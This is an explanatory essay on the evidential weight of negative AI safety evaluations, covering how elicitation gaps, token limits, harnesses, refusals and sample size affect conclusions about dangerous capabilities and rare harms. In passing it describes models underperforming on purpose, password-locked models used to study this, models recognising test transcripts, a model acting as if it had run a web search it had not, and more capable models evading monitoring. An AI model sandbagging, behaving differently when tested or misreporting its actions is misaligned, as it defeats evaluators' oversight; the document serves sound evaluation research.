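Outsiders can sometimes strengthen a weak argument with later evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion about automated research on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own later evaluations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of such work in key domains, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those domains. The lack of reports is evidence because months of public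 use amount to a large, uncontrolled test, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### What happens when the inability argument no longer holds

As long as a model seems incapable, the other conditions for harm hardly affect the risk estimate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model could carry out some catastrophic action, and a 2% chance of harm if it could. The risk is then 0.1%. If the next model is 90% likely to be capable and nothing else has changed, the risk is 1.8%, eighteen times as high.

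The 2% may also be little more than a guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the first model's risk is between 0.01% and 1%, which many people would accept without looking further. The second model's risk is between 0.18% and 18%, so the evaluator needs to know how well the safeguards work and whether the model would try to cause harm. Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's case weak on both subjects. The chance of harm could also rise, since a more capable model may be better at getting around monitoring.

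Developers' safety frameworks commonly look for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous one and leave time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict the size of the gap between the two. Both capabilities might even arrive together if one improvement produces them. Evaluators can also recognise a precursor late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the assessment covered. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

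### How quickly a negative result expires

A negative result describes a particular model using particular tools at a particular price. The model is the most obvious of these to change. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, AISI saw the accuracy of leading models rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Since then, models have often improved before evaluators published their results. METR recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. When METR published these observations on 9 November, it referred readers to a newer and better-informed assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

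New tools can make a test result out of date even if the model stays the same, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, and so can falling prices. Suppose a model completes an attack once in a thousand independent attempts, at $100 each. An attacker would spend $100,000 on average for one success, which might deter most people. If the price of an attempt falls to $1, one success with the same model would cost $1,000 on average.

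An evaluator can allow for this by giving the result an expiry date. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous after a negative result, and each month there is a further 5% chance that new tools or lower prices make a harmless model dangerous. The probability rises to 30% after six months and 49% after a year. If a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing harm, the risk of harm rises from 0.1% to 0.6% after six months and nearly 1% after a year. A developer unwilling to accept more than 0.5% would have to test again after four months. The monthly figure is invented, and a real one would be difficult to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

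The developer of a closed model can run a new test and restrict access if the result is positive. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the original negative result would have to remain true whatever tools people later build.

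## How much is a negative result worth if the model was not tested at full strength?

An evaluator can get a negative result from a capable model by testing it badly. The model may refuse the question, misread a poor prompt, lack a tool it needs or run out of computing time. The evaluator may also skip extra training that an attacker might give the model, or allow one attempt where an attacker would make fifty. All of these lower the test's sensitivity. A model that underperforms on purpose lowers it further, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

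The table shows how this changes the odds, starting from a 50% chance that the model has the capability and assuming a 5% false-positive rate. The last column assumes, as in earlier examples, that a capable model has a 2% chance of causing harm.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a negative result | Chance of capability after a positive result | Chance of capability after a negative result | Risk of harm after a negative result |
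|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.10% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 93% | 24% | 0.48% |
| 40% | 0.63 | 89% | 39% | 0.77% |

Weak testing barely changes the meaning of a positive result, but it makes a negative result much weaker evidence. A negative result from a test with 95% sensitivity cuts a 1% risk estimate by nine-tenths, while one from a test with 40% sensitivity cuts it by less than a quarter.

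Several small shortcomings in testing can combine to make the sensitivity that low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a capable model answers instead of refusing, an 80% chance that it then has the tools it needs, and a 70% chance that the time limit is long enough. Multiplying these gives a sensitivity of about 50%, and a negative result leaves a 34% chance that the model is capable.

Evaluators rarely know the sensitivity, but they can still do the calculation. If the three values in the table seem equally likely, the right figure is their average, 68%, which leaves a 25% chance that the model has the capability after a negative result. An evaluator who assumes the testing was good would put that chance at 5%.

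### The same model under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. The games aren't dangerous, but they show unusually clearly how much a test setup can understate a model's ability. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize gave the same model 70.3% on the standard setup.

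The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

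OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize found the same effect when it ran both harnesses itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The gap was widest when the testers set the model to reason only briefly, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. The adapted run also cost less, about $21,000 compared with $38,000, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the standard harness's lower score. A poorly suited harness can also lower the scores on every test in a suite at once.

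ARC Prize now reports both scores. It reasonably keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The higher score is a better guide to what a model can't do.

### How much more computing time reveals

Most agent evaluations limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use on a task. Until late 2025 this limit seldom mattered, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens only added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when AISI and Irregular raised the limits on their private hacking tests, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

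A low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the test would have had a sensitivity of zero for the full attack, so a negative result would have been no evidence that a model couldn't complete it with more tokens.

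AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so evaluators who rely on the lower limit may also assume their negative results stay valid for longer than they do.

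In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside hacking. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones and up to 999 answers allowed per attempt. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but the benefit of more tokens varied a lot. Newer models generally did more with large budgets, so a fixed limit can hide a growing share of what models can do even as scores rise. The methods were deliberately simple, and a determined team could probably get more out of the models.

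Sometimes a harness that looks worse is only slower. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's models scored much higher with one harness than the other at the standard time limit, but most of the gap disappeared when the testers allowed up to 32 times as long.

More computing time doesn't always improve a model's score. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible gains from a larger budget for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. When scores level off like this, a negative result is more believable, because running out of tokens no longer explains it. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because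 of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps.

### What attackers can add by changing the model

An attacker with a copy of the model can improve it as well as run it for longer. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open-weight coding model and a budget of eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, or the equivalent. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrote after failing, further training on the model's own successful solutions, and changes to how the agent organised its work. Without help from a stronger model or outside information, they raised its score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the starting point.

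The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, and the model is now old, so the 40% is a poor guide to what the same effort would add today. The low cost is more informative, because an evaluator who skips these steps to save money may be leaving out something an attacker can easily afford.

### Testing before and after safeguards

GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals hid a capability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of the same underlying model, which were again asked for ways past DNA suppliers' screening. Every version with the full public safeguards refused every request, while a version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%.

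SecureBio also tested a version in between, which was still trained to refuse dangerous requests but had no classifiers, the separate programs that block them. This version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. The classifiers had hidden this weakness in the public versions, and the version without safeguards had no refusals to examine.

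Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should always publish results from both before and after safety mitigations are applied. If a model lacks the dangerous capability but rarely refuses harmful requests, it may be safe to release, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. If it has the capability and refuses reliably, it may be safe to offer as a monitored service but not as a download, because people who have the weights can remove the refusals.

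They illustrated this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on questions about dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with only 10% to 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on the chemistry questions. o1 would therefore have looked similar to GPT-4o if only capability had been tested, and to Gemini if only refusals had been.

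Testing how often a model refuses a dangerous task is useful even when the model seems unable to do it. Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, and reply that refusal results help the developer prepare for more capable models. A simpler reply is that neither argument, from inability or from refusal, is certain. At 70% sensitivity, a negative result leaves a 0.48% risk of harm. If tests also show that the safeguards remove nine-tenths of that risk, it falls to about 0.05%.

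Another objection is that creating a version without safeguards is dangerous because someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this, but the developer still has to count the extra chance of theft as a drawback of the test.

Even a version with reduced safeguards may refuse some questions, and evaluators have to decide how to score the refusals. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 20, its score is 40% when refusals count as wrong, 50% when evaluators leave them out and 60% when they count as correct. SecureBio leaves them out, which assumes that the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the rest, but it might have done better.

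*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's report on the model, which says that OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. The post's author suspects that this explains the few large jumps in the model's biology scores. Counting refusals as correct can therefore produce false positives, but it is still the best method for supporting a negative result. If the score stays below the danger level even with refusals counted as correct, refusals can't explain the low score.

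### Measuring what a test misses

Researchers can make positive controls by hiding a skill they know a model has. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a model that answers correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. Evaluators without the password can try to bring out the skill, and if they fail, they have missed a skill the model has.

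Suppose they test 20 different models of this kind and succeed with 14. The estimated sensitivity is 70%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If a new model had even odds of being capable before testing, a negative result would leave between an 11% and a 36% chance that it is capable. This range is wide, but much better than having no measurement.

The controls also have to fail in the way the evaluators are worried about. A password-locked model resembles one that is holding back, but testing one reveals little about whether the token limit is high enough or the tools are good. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for tokens by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. A model later found to be capable can also serve as a control. GPT-6 Astra can clearly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, so its score of 17.5%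 with the standard harness shows how much ability that harness can miss.

Better elicitation can provide far more evidence than a longer list of questions. In Kaur's example, the sharper red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless responses on a benchmark where dangerous models produce harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000.

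One way to strengthen a test is to train the model specifically for the dangerous task before testing it. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed the leading companies' public reports for *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. Only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained this way, and Adler found limited evidence that it was doing so.

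Developers have also been vague about their test conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with a published reporting standard and finds that all of them lacked detail on elicitation conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without these conditions, a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about "a testing configuration". AISI found in 2026 that some organisations reported token and time limits, but not consistently.

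In May 2026 AISI published results from hacking tasks run with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness, and stated that both choices made the results understate what the models can do. It kept the limit because models succeeded so often without it that their scores could no longer be compared. Because AISI disclosed this, readers know they can use the results to follow progress over time but need other evidence of what a model can't do.

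### Can a test be too strong?

A positive result can also overstate the risk, if evaluators spent months getting the model to do something that no real attacker could get it to do. Microsoft's safety framework ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Microsoft for this but notes that the framework doesn't specify those resources.

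Feedback is one example. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right and let them keep trying. A hacker gets much the same feedback in practice, because it is usually obvious when a break-in has worked. Someone following laboratory advice may wait days to learn that a step failed, and may never learn why. A biology score that depends on immediate feedback would be weak evidence of what that person could do.

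The number of attempts raises a similar problem. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can try to crack a copied file as often as they like, but repeated attempts to log in to a live system may lock the account or alert its defenders. A success rate of one in fifty is therefore serious for the file but much less so for the live system.

Testing too hard also makes results less informative, but mostly the positive ones. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a particular kind of attacker could get dangerous help from the model, and again starts with a probability of 50%. A very strong test detects 95% of the models that could give this help, but it also gives a positive result for 40% of those that couldn't, because it brings out abilities the attacker would never reach. A positive result then raises the probability only to 70%, while a negative result still lowers it to 8%, almost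 as far as the 5% in the first table. So it makes sense to run the strong test first, stop if the result is negative, and test again under the attacker's conditions if it is positive.

Evaluators testing a model's hacking ability often needn't worry about using too much computing time, because criminals can afford it too. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and none cost more than $60. AISI also found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no technical skill to get this gain. Evaluators have a better case for leaving out expensive special training if they are concerned with amateur attackers, who may get even less from a model than a modest test does.

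That case depends on who can get the weights. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task only after special training, and there is a 2% chance of harm if attackers can train it. If the developer keeps the weights private, blocks customers from doing such training, and the chance of theft is 3%, the risk by this route is 0.06%. If the developer publishes the weights, the risk is the full 2%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should do this kind of testing before they publish weights, since they will have no control over the model afterwards.

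## What does a run with no harmful outputs prove about a rare harm?

A model that can do something dangerous may still do it very rarely. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra can find ways past DNA suppliers' screening, but the versions with full public safeguards refused every time SecureBio asked. Knowing that a model has the skill isn't enough to work out how often such safeguards fail, which could be once in a thousand requests or once in a million.

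A run with no harmful outputs puts an upper limit on the rate of such outputs, and that limit depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n answers in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

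(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials.

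AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on all of them gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a clean run on it lowers the limit to 0.14%, or one in 701.

These limits can still allow a lot of harmful answers. If people send a model 100,000 dangerous requests a year, a rate of one in 701 means about 143 harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At a million dangerous requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one harmful answer a day on average. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million trials with no harmful answers. Most harmful answers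 would not lead to harm, because the other conditions for harm also have to hold, but a developer worried about a catastrophe may be unable to tolerate even a few.

The 95% in the rule of three means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on the prior.

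*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can matter. In its example, radiologists know that an injected dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). They give a new dye to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. But an analyst who had expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would be 95% sure after the 167 patients that it was below 0.11%.

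Using the upper limit to be cautious can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while the paper's best estimate of that rate gives about 5%. An evaluator who uses the upper limit for a test's false-positive rate will likewise underestimate the danger after a positive result.

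### How much a clean run changes the odds

Kaur compares two possible rates, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate that is some fraction r of it. The likelihood ratio is then:

**likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n**

Suppose an evaluation uses 520 prompts, and the elevated rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. A run with no harmful outputs has a 59% chance at the elevated rate and a 77% chance at the acceptable one, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%. If the elevated rate is instead 1 in 100, and the acceptable rate is again half that, the same result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lowers the probability from 50% to 7%. With those rates, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be.

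The table shows how many independent prompts, all without a harmful output, it takes to cut the odds of the elevated rate by a given factor. It assumes the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | Odds cut by 2 | Odds cut by 10 | Odds cut by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
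| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Test sets of the usual size are therefore large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones. If 100,000 prompts is the practical maximum, as Kaur assumes for illustration, a clean run can't halve the odds of any given rate below about 1 in 72,000.

How far the odds need to fall depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice if the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 ÷ L. By Bayes' rule, a clean run therefore justifies release if:

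**likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)**

A regulator who thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a ratio of 0.01 or less, which is the last column of the table. If the same regulator starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe, a ratio of 0.09 is enough. When the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, that takes 4,813 prompts instead of 9,204.

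L affects the number of prompts needed much less than the rarity of the harm does. Starting from even odds, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Kaur keeps L at 100 as the rate falls, which makes sense if the rarer harms are also worse. But for the same kind of harm, a model that fails a tenth as often does about a tenth of the damage, so L should fall too. If L is 100 at a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be about 10 at 1 in 10,000, and the regulator would need 46,049 prompts with no harmful output instead of 92,097.

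### Which rates to compare

The likelihood ratio of 0.77 is weak evidence partly because the two rates are so close together. If the alternative to a rate of 1 in 1,000 is a rate of zero, the alternative guarantees a clean run, and the likelihood ratio is (1 − p)^n, or 0.59 for 520 prompts. The probability of the elevated rate then falls from 50% to 37%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 2,302 prompts, half as many as before.

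Both comparisons are valid. Comparing with half the rate suits a developer who wants to show that a new model fails half as often as the old one, while comparing with zero suits someone who thinks the safeguards either have a particular flaw or don't. A published likelihood ratio for a run with no harmful outputs is hard to use unless the developer also reports the two rates being compared.

Most evaluators will also have more than two rates in mind. Suppose one gives a 50% chance that the rate is zero and divides the rest equally between 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After 520 clean answers, the probability that the rate is above zero falls only to 34%. But the expected rate falls from about 1 in 540 to about 1 in 6,100, because the run almost rules out a rate of 1 in 100. The clean run is weak evidence that the model never gives harmful answers, but fairly strong evidence that it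 gives fewer than the evaluator feared. An estimate of total harm should therefore fall by much more than 0.77 or 0.59 would suggest.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

All of these figures assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a name or a phrase, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

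**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the run is equivalent to about 274 independent trials. The upper limit on the rate rises from 0.57% to 1.1%, and Kaur's likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.87. If ρ were 1, the run would be equivalent to only 52 independent trials.

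Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for clean runs and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. Under that model, with an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the run in this example is equivalent to about 364 independent prompts. The design effect therefore overcorrects here, but the clean run is still weaker evidence than the same number of independent prompts would be.

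Repetition is a problem in AdvBench. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that over 45% of the benchmark's prompts are near-identical at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

Failures can also depend on a small detail within a template. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of simple mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. An OpenAI open-weight model had about 82% of its failures on one problem, about juggling balls, when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. An evaluator who left out that fraction would have missed most of those failures, however many other versions they ran. Wording can matter just as much for harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful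 answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Counting trials becomes harder still when a tester sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial would require starting again with a different tester or a fresh approach. Taking several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had taken five answers to each prompt. From this, readers can estimate how many prompts were risky, but not how often an individual answer was harmful, which is the rate that affects users.

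### From test prompts to real use

Even a very long run with no harmful outputs puts an upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs only for the kind of prompt tested. If a model gave harmful answers only to requests in Portuguese, a million clean answers in English would put no limit on its failure rate in Brazil. Kaur proves more generally that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to real requests, the rate in real use could be anything.

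Kaur also compared AdvBench and another public test set with about 9,000 messages from real users. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But the real messages came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may look more like the test prompts.

Test prompts may be harder than real ones, which would make the failure rate in a test a ceiling on the rate in use. OpenAI's data give this some support. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared how the company's models behaved after release with their results on prompts that had previously caused trouble. In most categories, the models failed on several per cent of the difficult prompts but in fewer than one in 1,000 real replies, mainly because most real conversations had nothing to do with the category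 being tested.

The same data show that such a ceiling is little help in detecting changes. Four successive models gave no unsafe answers to the test prompts about extremism, while their rate of unsafe replies in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Even if a test used randomly chosen real conversations, it would need about 65,000 replies, none of them unsafe, to rule out a rate of 4.6 per 100,000. For violent wrongdoing, the test failure rate fell by half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose by about a quarter.

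Williams and colleagues propose a test more closely linked to real use. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. It also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but labelled only 5.4% of real conversations that way. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

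The method still made some large errors. In one kind of misbehaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The real rate of this was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix. The method also assumes that future users will behave like past ones, and new tools or new kinds of attack could change that.

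It doesn't remove the sample-size problem either. With about 700,000 real conversations, the team could expect to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred at a rate above roughly 3 per 100,000, assuming its auditors never miss anything that appears at least ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

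### Estimating rates too rare to observe

The main way around the sample-size problem is to record how close the model came to a harmful answer, not only whether it gave one. A model that refuses a request once may comply if asked thousands of times. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

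*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, estimates each request's probability of drawing a harmful answer and looks at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ten times as many requests halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A test that took one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found nothing harmful.

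Jones and colleagues make their forecasts by plotting the ten riskiest requests in the test on a scale where this pattern is straight, then fitting a line and extending it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes and models they tried, the typical error was larger, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

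In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. Their forecasts also worked well in a smaller experiment with complete answers. The forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source and that users don't change their approach after a refusal, but a determined attacker would change it. Jones and colleagues checked the pattern only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, so using a thousand requests to forecast the riskiest of several billion would assume that the same straight-line trend continues well beyond anything they observed.

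Measuring these small probabilities directly takes many answers, and Angell and colleagues found a method that needs fewer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more readily, collect answers from the altered version, and count each harmful answer as only a fraction of one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that reliably recognises harmful answers.

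Kim and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by concentrating on inputs where failures have already appeared. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would normally take ten million runs, and in their best case their method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. But the method needs some failures to identify which inputs to concentrate on, so it can't help much when none have appeared.

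Another approach is to search for increasingly severe responses. An evaluator finds the worst tenth of the model's responses, searches for similar prompts that produce still worse ones, and repeats. After three such steps, the search reaches a level of severity that only one response in 1,000 would reach by chance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They warn that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, not to real use. The method also needs milder cases that lead towards the severe ones. Answer length increases gradually, so it provides them, but if a model refuses every dangerous request in the same words until the one time it complies, there are no milder cases to guide the search.

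These methods can also fail without obvious signs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one earlier method, which searches for prompts that trigger a rare output, often finds none for the rarest outputs and estimates their rate as zero. Other methods, which use the model's internal activity, tend to overestimate the rates of rare events. An evaluator can check for both errors by first testing the method on a failure whose rate is known from brute-force sampling.

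## What does an uplift trial show when it finds no significant difference?

A test of the model alone doesn't show whether a person could use its help. An uplift trial measures this directly. But laboratory trials take weeks of many people's time, so they tend to be small, and small trials often end in "no significant difference". The numbers behind that phrase usually support a more specific conclusion than the ones some readers draw, that the model is harmless or that the trial was useless.

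### The largest laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without written instructions or technical help from staff. Three of the five tasks modelled the core sequence of steps for making a virus, using harmless materials.

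All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using AI and were then randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use the internet, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

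The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. A ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean they doubled the completion rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

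The p-value was 0.76, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time. The researchers therefore couldn't reject the hypothesis of no effect, but a p-value can't support that hypothesis either.

### What the interval and the power add

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Here, the range includes a large reduction in the completion rate, no effect and a doubling, but not a tripling. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes a ratio of 1, or no effect. The ends of the interval show which effects the trial ruled out.

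Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer people did. Using the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the researchers calculated that they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

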